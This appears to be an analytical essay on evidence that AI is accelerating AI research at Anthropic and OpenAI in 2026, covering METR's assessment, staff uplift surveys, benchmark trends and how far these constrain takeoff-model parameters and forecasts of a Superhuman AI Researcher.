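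METR thinks these figures understate the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that required them to do half their tasks unaided, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

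Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10% instead of 26%.

Working with several agents at once also made it hard to record how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The results are best read as a rough minimum for coding uplift among open-source developers in late 2025. AI companies in 2026 have better models and spend far more to run them.

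### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later, in April 2026, they estimated 4 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues noted in August. The later figure is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers.

Outsiders have doubted that figure. Redwood Research thought AI was very unlikely to be as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. In its own survey of AI users, METR warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

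Counts of finished work avoid this problem but are hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. Optimising a given piece of code is only one part of research, so research did not become 52 times as fast.

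Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa still found a labour uplift above 2 under every model tried, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with this conclusion.

### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI published similar measurements in September. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Ranked by agent use, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

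An agent-workday is worth much less than a researcher's day if the agent often fails or needs help. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. Agents mostly wrote code, monitored experiments and solved technical problems, and high-level planning was a minimal share of their output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025. The company gave no figure for the overall speedup but expected it to be smaller than these measures suggest.

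People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents need more guidance from them as tasks become more complex.

This division of labour is compatible with a large speedup, because people can supply the direction while AI does the rest. If AI did 70% of the work but none of the planning, researchers could spend all their time on the remaining 30% and do 3.3 times as much of it. But this division also makes a very high uplift on the whole job harder to believe.

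### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR measured the pace of progress itself. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August to late October 2026, a small METR team examined the company's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Mowshowitz. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

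The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link it to Epoch AI's public data, so its scores can't be compared directly with public ones.

METR found that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent rate is about 29 points a year in METR's chart, which implies about 15 before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR combined these results with its private evidence to reach its overall estimate of a doubling.

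The finding applies to tasks with clear criteria for success. It may not hold for research problems whose goals are vague or whose results take months to judge.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing, and steady growth produces a steady pace of progress, so only a faster growth rate could have increased that pace. If training compute normally accounts for a third of progress and everything else continued as before, doubling the overall pace would require compute to grow four times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A company that had been tripling its training compute each year would have to increase it 81-fold a year. Tadepalli's argument is different because it concerns research compute, the chips used for experiments, which can speed up algorithmic progress without making the final training run larger.

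The 80% share for AI is METR's tentative guess. METR thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025, so AI's contribution must have grown during 2026. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) counted 11 researchers quoted in the report. Two mentioned hiring as a main cause, and another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so the missing material may strengthen the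 case without settling it.

The redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check which limits it considered.

Anthropic was more confident in public than in private that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In August, it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this statement gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

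The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. Cotra explains that Anthropic counts an observed or expected doubling of the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided the acceleration plausibly comes from AI doing that research. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, thought the company had already crossed it.

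METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) puts the possible crossing even earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Why the public scores stayed on a straight line

The best public ECI scores rose at a steady rate until June 2026, although METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025. The two findings are consistent because Anthropic was not setting most of the records when it sped up. A company that is behind can double its pace without raising the best scores until it takes the lead.

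The public scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. From Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they rose by about 23 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI's pace changed much less. Its models' scores rose by about 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and by about 18 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

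Opus 4.5 only matched GPT-5's score, but Fable 5 then took the lead. If Anthropic kept up its faster pace, the best scores among public models should have started rising faster after that. The high scores of autumn 2026 fit this, but a few records are not enough to confirm it.

Unreleased models account for some of the remaining difference. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and no change in pace before or after it. Adding the newest internal models makes that explanation harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with an earlier model. But the internal models are not all independent evidence. According to dprkay, two of them share dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. They may be different versions of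 the same pretrained models.

### Could something other than AI explain it?

Mythos Preview accounts for part of the steeper line. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but the later, weaker Opus 4.7 only 1.0 point above it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos may have used unusually large amounts of compute, since leaked information described it as the first of a new tier of models larger than Opus. If so, progress could slow again once compute returns to its trend. Anthropic might also have optimised more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its index relative to Epoch AI's.

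dprkay tested the idea of a jump by using Claude to redraw METR's chart. A jump at Mythos fits well, but only together with a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start helping researchers makes the later slope 1.7 times as steep. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached a doubling only recently. A larger model can therefore explain part of the measured change, but probably not all of it.

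A more serious rival explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may have started using large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that speedup to coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic had a similar speedup about a year later, and each company sped up only once.

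This explanation fits the public scores well. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents caused Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI should have accelerated a second time, but its scores show only a modest increase so far. However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before METR's turning point, so the explanation works only if the large gains came later, from scaling up the method. METR also had evidence about the causes that outsiders lack, and it accepted that factors other than AI mattered more at first. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI help could have sustained it in 2026.

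The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, after reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can raise that share from 5% to 50% only once. Help from AI, however, should keep growing as the models improve.

Pretraining loss could help distinguish them sooner. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so a speedup caused only by reinforcement learning would leave its trend unchanged. If AI is speeding up research in general, loss should eventually start to fall faster. OpenAI published its loss curve in November, and Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so outsiders can now compare the two.

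### From a doubling to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues had to separate AI's contribution from everything else. Speedups multiply, so one way to divide a doubling is to give AI 80% of it on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 = 1.74

The other causes then contribute a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, and the two factors multiply to 2. Assigning AI 80% of the extra speed instead gives it a factor of 1 + 0.8, or 1.8. Starting from the measured 1.9 gives 1.67 by the first method and 1.72 by the second, so the choice of method matters little.

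The inputs matter much more. The table applies the logarithmic method to a range of total accelerations and AI shares. The first and last rows show the ends of the range that would not have surprised METR. The second row uses METR's result with all developers included.

| Total acceleration | AI share 20% | AI share 50% | AI share 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
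| 2 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

If reinforcement learning caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, a figure near 1.2 is more plausible than 1.7, even if the doubling itself is real.

A factor of 1.7 is also hard to reconcile with other evidence of how much AI helps. It corresponds to a labour uplift of about 3.7. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it four times as fast, as staff reported in April, AI would also have to make the rest of their work about 3.4 times as productive. But OpenAI's account of what its agents do suggests that AI helps less with planning than with coding. So 1.7 is too high unless Anthropic's staff have gained much more from AI since April, or faster labour speeds up progress more than the usual formula implies.

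### What the August forecast implied

In August, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated coding uplift to predict the Automated Coder. They tracked uplift minus 1, which is the gain over working without AI and equals zero when AI doesn't help. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a gain that doubles every 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

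log₂(19) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. In the full model's median case, the required uplift is 32, which would add less than four months. The starting value matters more. The wait would shorten to 13 months if we started from the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, and lengthen to 33 months if we started from 1.2, roughly the higher result of METR's second trial.

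The doubling time came partly from the staff surveys. When uplift rises from 1.25 to 4, the gain (uplift minus 1) rises from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or about one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months in deference to researchers who thought the growth was slower.

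The doubling time stays the same if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but if they exaggerate more as the models become more impressive, the true gain is growing more slowly than they report. For example, if the true uplift in April was 2 instead of 4, the gain doubled only twice in those seven months.

Kokotajlo's settings imply a coding uplift of about 2.5 by mid-November. If AI helped only with coding, and coding took half of researchers' time, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, the coding uplift would have to be nearly 14, which the August extrapolation doesn't reach until early 2028. Assuming AI helped only with coding, METR's estimate put Anthropic about 15 months ahead of the forecast. The lead would be smaller if AI also helped with other kinds of research.

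### Who expected this much?

Most forecasts for late 2026 were well below 1.7. Forecasts that used another measure have been converted to AI-attributable acceleration in the table, so those figures are approximate.

| Forecast | Made in | AI-attributable acceleration in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's default run | 2023 | Below 1.2 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | 1.45 |
| Uplift extrapolation, coding help only | August 2026 | 1.2 |
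| Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model | August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance of 1.7 or more |
| Inferred from METR's assessment | November 2026 | 1.7 (1.2–2.4) |

Forecasts from outside the AI Futures Project were also too low if 1.7 is right. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026 and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz was less surprised, partly because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier.

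The surprise is smaller for the industry as a whole. METR's ratio is 1.4 when all developers are included. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration too, the speedup from AI would be about 1.3, which is close to several of the forecasts. But takeoff models usually simulate the leading company, so Anthropic is the fairer comparison.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that an acceleration of 1.7 puts reality 5 months ahead of AI 2027, which would reach that level around April 2027. This lead depends on how one converts the scenario's figures, which describe only algorithmic progress, into overall progress. If algorithms account for half of all progress, an overall acceleration of 1.7 requires them to improve 2.4 times as fast. The scenario has them improving 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026 and 4 times as fast in March 2027. If growth is smooth between those dates, they would reach 2.4 in late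 January, which shortens the lead to two to three months.

On either calculation, AI's contribution to research had the scenario's worst grade in February but was ahead of schedule in November. Lifland and colleagues also considered an acceleration from AI of 1.2 for May 2026. If that is right, most of AI's contribution came within six months, and a forecaster watching the data in spring would have seen little sign of it.

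The scenario's 1.45 was also closer to METR's estimate than the forecast implied by the scenario writers' extrapolation 16 months later. The writers had lowered their estimate of AI's usefulness after METR's 2025 trial. This was reasonable, since the trial was the best experiment available, but it tested open-source developers using early-2025 tools and gave little evidence of how quickly AI companies would benefit from much better tools.

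## Which model parameters does the record constrain?

The record up to late 2026 gives fairly good estimates of how fast effective compute and time horizons have grown, but only rough estimates of how much AI speeds up research today. It gives very little information about what would happen once AI did all of the research. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is mostly evidence about the present speedup, so the parameters that set the length of takeoff are still largely a matter of judgement.

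### Growth rates

Epoch AI estimates from trends that effective compute grew about twelvefold a year up to early 2025. Growth since then can be checked against the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past models that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 ECI points. The best public scores rose by 14 to 15 points a year until June 2026. If better algorithms add as many points as the equivalent increase in compute, effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year.

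The total rate of improvement is better known than the shares that come from compute and from algorithms. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute can't explain, so an error in estimating compute's contribution also causes an error in the estimate for algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of algorithmic progress in pretraining, 3-fold a year, and two for the whole development process, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. The gains in pretraining also seem to depend on scale, at about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones.

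On METR's tasks, the time horizon has recently doubled every three to four and a half months. Its length on other tasks is much less certain. Redwood Research puts the 50% horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check. It had expected a gap of only about four times. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 20 equals 17 months of progress. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, Redwood Research thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, while Naam found much larger gaps between extrapolated horizons and the companies' internal figures. For models that use the horizon on real AI research, the record therefore constrains the growth rate well but the starting value poorly.

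### How large is the present uplift?

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that the latest model made their work up to 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is close to the tenfold labour uplift she thinks doubling overall progress may require.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) tests such figures by working out what a company should be willing to give up to keep its AI. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best models. The 98% figure assumes that one researcher working seven times as fast is worth about 50 at normal speed, because larger teams duplicate work. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. The uplift of 3.7 that fits METR's assessment is worth about 93% of the researchers or 80% of the experiment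 compute by the same conversions.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, about what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute, which Tadepalli converts into a labour uplift of about 1.3. That would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%, but these figures leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

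The uplift is clearly growing, though nobody has measured the rate well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The uplift reported by staff rose from 4x in April to 12x in October. Taken literally, this means the gain over working without AI went from 3 to 11, doubling about every three months. But the April survey covered coding and the October polls covered all work, so the two figures may not be comparable.

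### Is r above 1?

The returns to research, r, determine whether fully automated software research would speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that research effort grows threefold a year, because staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. They use the same figure for software efficiency, which gives an r of 1.

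This result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. The table changes only that estimate. The last column gives the increase in research productivity per ECI point that would make AI progress self-sustaining.

| Yearly growth of software efficiency | r | Increase needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

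Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at 9% per point. This is too low for self-sustaining progress in the first three rows but enough in the last. Their conclusion that AI progress can't yet sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on a growth rate for which published estimates differ more than threefold.

The method works only while research effort and software both grow steadily, which may no longer be the case. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If those agents already do a sizeable part of the research, effort has grown much faster than threefold a year, and estimates that still assume threefold growth will be too high for r.

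Earlier studies looked at other kinds of software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a 2024 paper by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho the most detailed study of returns to software research. The 2024 paper estimated r in several settings and found that it might be high enough for runaway growth, but the evidence was inconclusive. A later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues cite, gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

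Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would bring AI progress to ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. But the speed also depends on λ and the starting rate. With λ = 0.6 and a threefold yearly improvement at the start, reaching that pace would take three to eight years for the same values of r.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

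*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace staff with experiments should respond by buying much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures the strength of this response. If σ is 0, research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, and if it is well above 1, they can largely replace each other.

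They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58. They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, reasoning that larger models need larger experiments, and σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The same data therefore support nearly opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments must grow with the models.

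The next table shows how much is at stake. It gives labour and compute equal weight, holds compute fixed and increases labour 100-fold.

| σ | Increase in research effort | Condition for runaway software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold | r above 1 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10-fold | r above 2 |
| 0.87 (central value in the AI Futures Model) | 7-fold | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |
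| 0.5 | 2-fold | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |
| 0 | None | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the condition for an explosion when σ is below 1 fairly implausible, because it would also allow an explosion with a constant human staff. However, the conditions describe the very long run. If σ is 0.87, the ceiling on research effort is about 100 times its present level, so research could speed up enormously before compute stopped the acceleration. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is only twice the present level.

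The data behind this important number are weak. Headcounts include sales and product staff, and the researchers assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research and training compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments, which would make research compute about nine times training compute. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the estimates, but a ratio that changed over the years could badly distort them, especially the one based on frontier experiments.

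Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and AI might get better at this.

METR's assessment adds a little evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the most extreme view, in which extra labour hardly helps unless compute accelerates too. The doubling doesn't test the more moderate view that compute would cap the speedup at several times today's pace. Even the argument against the extreme view depends on how much experiment compute grew, because METR did not rule out that growth as a cause. Tadepalli points out that, in Redwood Research's formula, having twice as much experiment compute as the trend predicts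 would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That is more than the factor of 1.15 left for all other causes if AI gets 80% of the credit for a doubling.

### The last tasks and research taste

Every takeoff model has a parameter for the level of capability at which AI can do all AI research. Observations made before AI reaches that level can't determine it, though the speed of automation so far might help predict it. In Kwa's simpler model for METR, effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for AI to go from automating half of research tasks to automating 73%. At twelvefold growth a year, that takes between 7 and 20 months. The balance between labour and compute has little effect on the date the model predicts, because both are growing fast.

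Anthropic's and Kwa's automation figures can't be plotted on the same curve, because Anthropic counts only work that AI finishes with little supervision, while Kwa also counts help with smaller pieces. Kwa assumed that AI had automated 25% to 50% of research tasks in January, two months before Anthropic's figure was 1%. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% in five months therefore can't be used to test Kwa's range, even though it looks much faster than that range allows.

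*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes two processes that speed up research as software improves: companies can run more AI labour, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The slower process limits research. If people must still do 10% of the tasks and nothing can replace them, even unlimited AI labour makes research at most ten times as fast. Reducing the share to 5% doubles that limit. Efficiency gains alone can't start an intelligence explosion if the human share shrinks too slowly, even when r looks well above 1.

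Research taste is among the hardest remaining skills to measure. Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about its research, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that AI taste is improving quickly on the decisions Anthropic could score, but it gives little information about choices whose results take months to appear, or about the value of taste beyond the human range. If the best human researcher is worth four typical ones and stands three standard deviations above them, the AI Futures Model's assumption implies that an AI nine standard deviations above them is worth 64, which no human data can confirm.

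Tadepalli raises a separate problem for forecasts of superintelligence, which is that automating AI research produces more capable AI in other fields only if the necessary data exist or AI can do without them. METR's evidence concerns AI research, so it doesn't count against the view that a shortage of real-world data will stop progress elsewhere.

### Keeping only the runs that fit

Conditioning is one way to combine these uncertain parameters with new evidence. The modeller runs a simulation thousands of times with randomly drawn parameters, discards the runs that don't match the observation, and examines the rest. Suppose 300 of 10,000 runs reach an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 by November 2026. The median arrival date in those 300 runs becomes the new forecast. If nearly all of them have unusually good research taste, the observation is also evidence for good research taste.

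Lifland and colleagues filtered runs of the AI Futures Model this way after METR's report. The runs that passed had a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo's settings had given a 50% chance of reaching that milestone before 2029, so the filter moved the median almost two years earlier. In the median run that passed, AI already matched the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026.

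Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the forecast later. In most runs that reach 1.7 in November, the acceleration from AI is below 1.2 in May and then grows very steeply. The May requirement removes many of the steepest runs, so the remaining runs accelerate more slowly in 2027 as well.

The method treats the observation as exact, which matters when the model considered it so unlikely. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the August model was right to give a 4% chance to an acceleration of about 1.7, and in all other cases the true figure is about 1.2. An assessment like METR's would point to 1.7 half the time if that were correct, and 15% of the time if the truth were 1.2. The probability that the acceleration really is 1.7 is then

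(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 12%

Discarding every other run raises this from 4% to 100%. That is reasonable if the 4% was a mistake, as the modellers now believe. But then the remaining runs are extreme runs of a model that has just failed, so the date they give deserves less trust than a forecast from the typical runs of a model that had been predicting well.

### Simpler routes to 2027

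For this reason, Lifland and colleagues also ran several simple models. The table gives each one's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
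| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The taste extrapolation assumes no further acceleration, so its early date comes entirely from the faster recent pace. The date is July or September, depending on whether the calculation includes parameter uncertainty. The ECI method assumes that each new point adds a larger factor of uplift than the one before. It gives December if the staff's reports of their own uplift are accurate, and July if AI contributed nothing meaningful until a year ago.

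Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress can keep accelerating without more chips. Lifland and colleagues infer that the Superhuman AI Researcher would then arrive in 2027. Because the model assumes this condition, its timeline isn't evidence that r is high enough or that compute won't be a bottleneck. Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project that the condition holds, and thinks the evidence "could still go either way".

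The six dates agree closely, but they aren't independent. Most of the methods use METR's assessment, Anthropic's reports about its own work, or both. If those sources overstate AI's contribution, most of the dates are too early for the same reason.

### Where the August model went wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's parameter values and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. One leading candidate concerns coding shortly before the Automated Coder milestone, when a small error in how much AI can automate produces a large error in the speed of research. Automating 95% of coding tasks instead of 90%, for example, doubles what people can do on the rest.

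The ECI-based extrapolation suggests a related error. Lifland and colleagues conclude that each ECI point must recently have multiplied uplift by a larger factor than before, so a model that kept the old factor would have underestimated the growth in uplift even with a perfect ECI forecast.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into stages to see which of his estimates the evidence changes. A higher ECI gives a company more effective labour, the labour raises total research effort, and the effort raises the ECI again. Davidson changed his mind most about how much labour the company gains. Anthropic's scores rose by about two years' worth of normal progress, and he would have expected such a large gain in labour to require a much bigger rise. He became only slightly more optimistic that labour can raise research effort without more compute, and somewhat more optimistic about how much progress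 that effort produces.

These conclusions depend on each other. Someone who doubts that AI contributed much must explain the faster progress by something else, such as more hiring, more experiments or research that became easier. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute mattered about as much as AI help. If so, the August model may have been nearly right about AI's contribution, and the conversion from METR's report to 1.7 would be the larger error.

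### What two points leave open

Even if both accelerations are correct, they don't determine the next year. The gain over no acceleration rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, a factor of 3.5 in six months. If it keeps growing by that factor, the acceleration in November 2027 is

1 + 0.7 × 3.5² = 9.6

If the gain instead grows by a constant 0.5 every six months, the acceleration is

1 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.7

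Both curves pass exactly through the two points. A third possibility is that Anthropic's staff have now adopted AI wherever it helps, and the acceleration stays near 1.7 until much better models arrive.

The November figure is also uncertain, and at METR's low estimate AI's contribution is only about 1.23. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR gives two possible reasons why the acceleration looks smaller across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The table repeats the calculation for several starting points.

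| May 2026 | November 2026 | November 2027, exponential | November 2027, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.23 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.05 | 1.23 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 70 | 4.8 |

With a figure of 1.2 for May and METR's low estimate for November, AI's contribution has hardly grown and both curves give 1.3. But if the true May figure was only 1.05, which no published measurement could distinguish from 1.2, the same November estimate leads to 5.9 on the exponential curve. Limits on compute would almost certainly prevent growth to the 70 in the last row, which shows that an exponential curve through two uncertain points is of little use.

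More observations will only slowly help distinguish exponential from linear growth. On the curves through 1.2 and 1.7, the acceleration in February 2027 would be 2.3 if growth is exponential and just under 2 if it is linear. By May the figures would be about 3.5 and 2.2, a gap about as large, in proportion, as the one between METR's central estimate and either end of its range.

### How reasoning training can look like feedback

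A late switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, nostalgebraist's rival explanation, could produce much the same record without any feedback. Suppose a company's scores normally rise by 15 points a year while it spends 0.5% of its training compute on reinforcement learning. Over the next year it raises that share to 50%, and each tenfold increase adds 7 points. The hundredfold increase then adds 14 points to the usual 15, so scores rise by 29 points that year, about the recent rate in METR's chart of Anthropic's models.

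If the share grows by the same factor each month, the extra points arrive evenly, so the chart shows a steeper straight line that looks like a lasting change in the pace of research. In the following year, the share can at most double, which adds about 2 points, and the pace falls back to 17 points a year. With feedback from AI research, the first year would look the same, but the pace would then stay near 29 or rise further.

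Staff surveys don't easily separate the two causes. Reinforcement learning also makes models better at coding, so researchers would report a growing uplift from AI even if most of the faster progress came from the new training method. Conditioning can't separate them either, because the filter takes AI's share of the acceleration as given. A one-off gain from a new method would also make r look too high, since it raises measured software progress without a matching rise in research effort.

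Real feedback can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some parts of training. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 55% of its earlier level, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even making that process infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency, so progress slows until AI can improve the other process. Similarly, code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

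A spurt like this would satisfy both of the AI Futures Project's filters, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, and AI would have caused it. It would still be a poor basis for predicting 2027 unless AI also began to improve the parts of research it had not yet helped with.

### How well the record fixes each parameter

| Parameter | What the evidence supports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of effective compute | About 10- to 12-fold a year until mid-2026, with an uncertain split between chips and algorithms | Well constrained |
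| Time-horizon doubling time | 3 to 4.5 months on METR's tasks, up to about 16 hours | Well constrained |
| Present labour uplift | From about 1.3 (OpenAI survey) to 12 (Anthropic polls), with 3.7 fitting METR's assessment | Partly constrained |
| Growth of uplift | Rising quickly, but exponential and linear growth both fit | Partly constrained |
| Returns to research, r | Roughly 0.8 to 2.1, on both sides of 1 | Partly constrained |
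| Substitution between labour and compute, σ | 2.58 or about 0 from the same data | Unconstrained |
| Capability needed for full automation | Judgement, plus early automation figures that use different definitions | Unconstrained |
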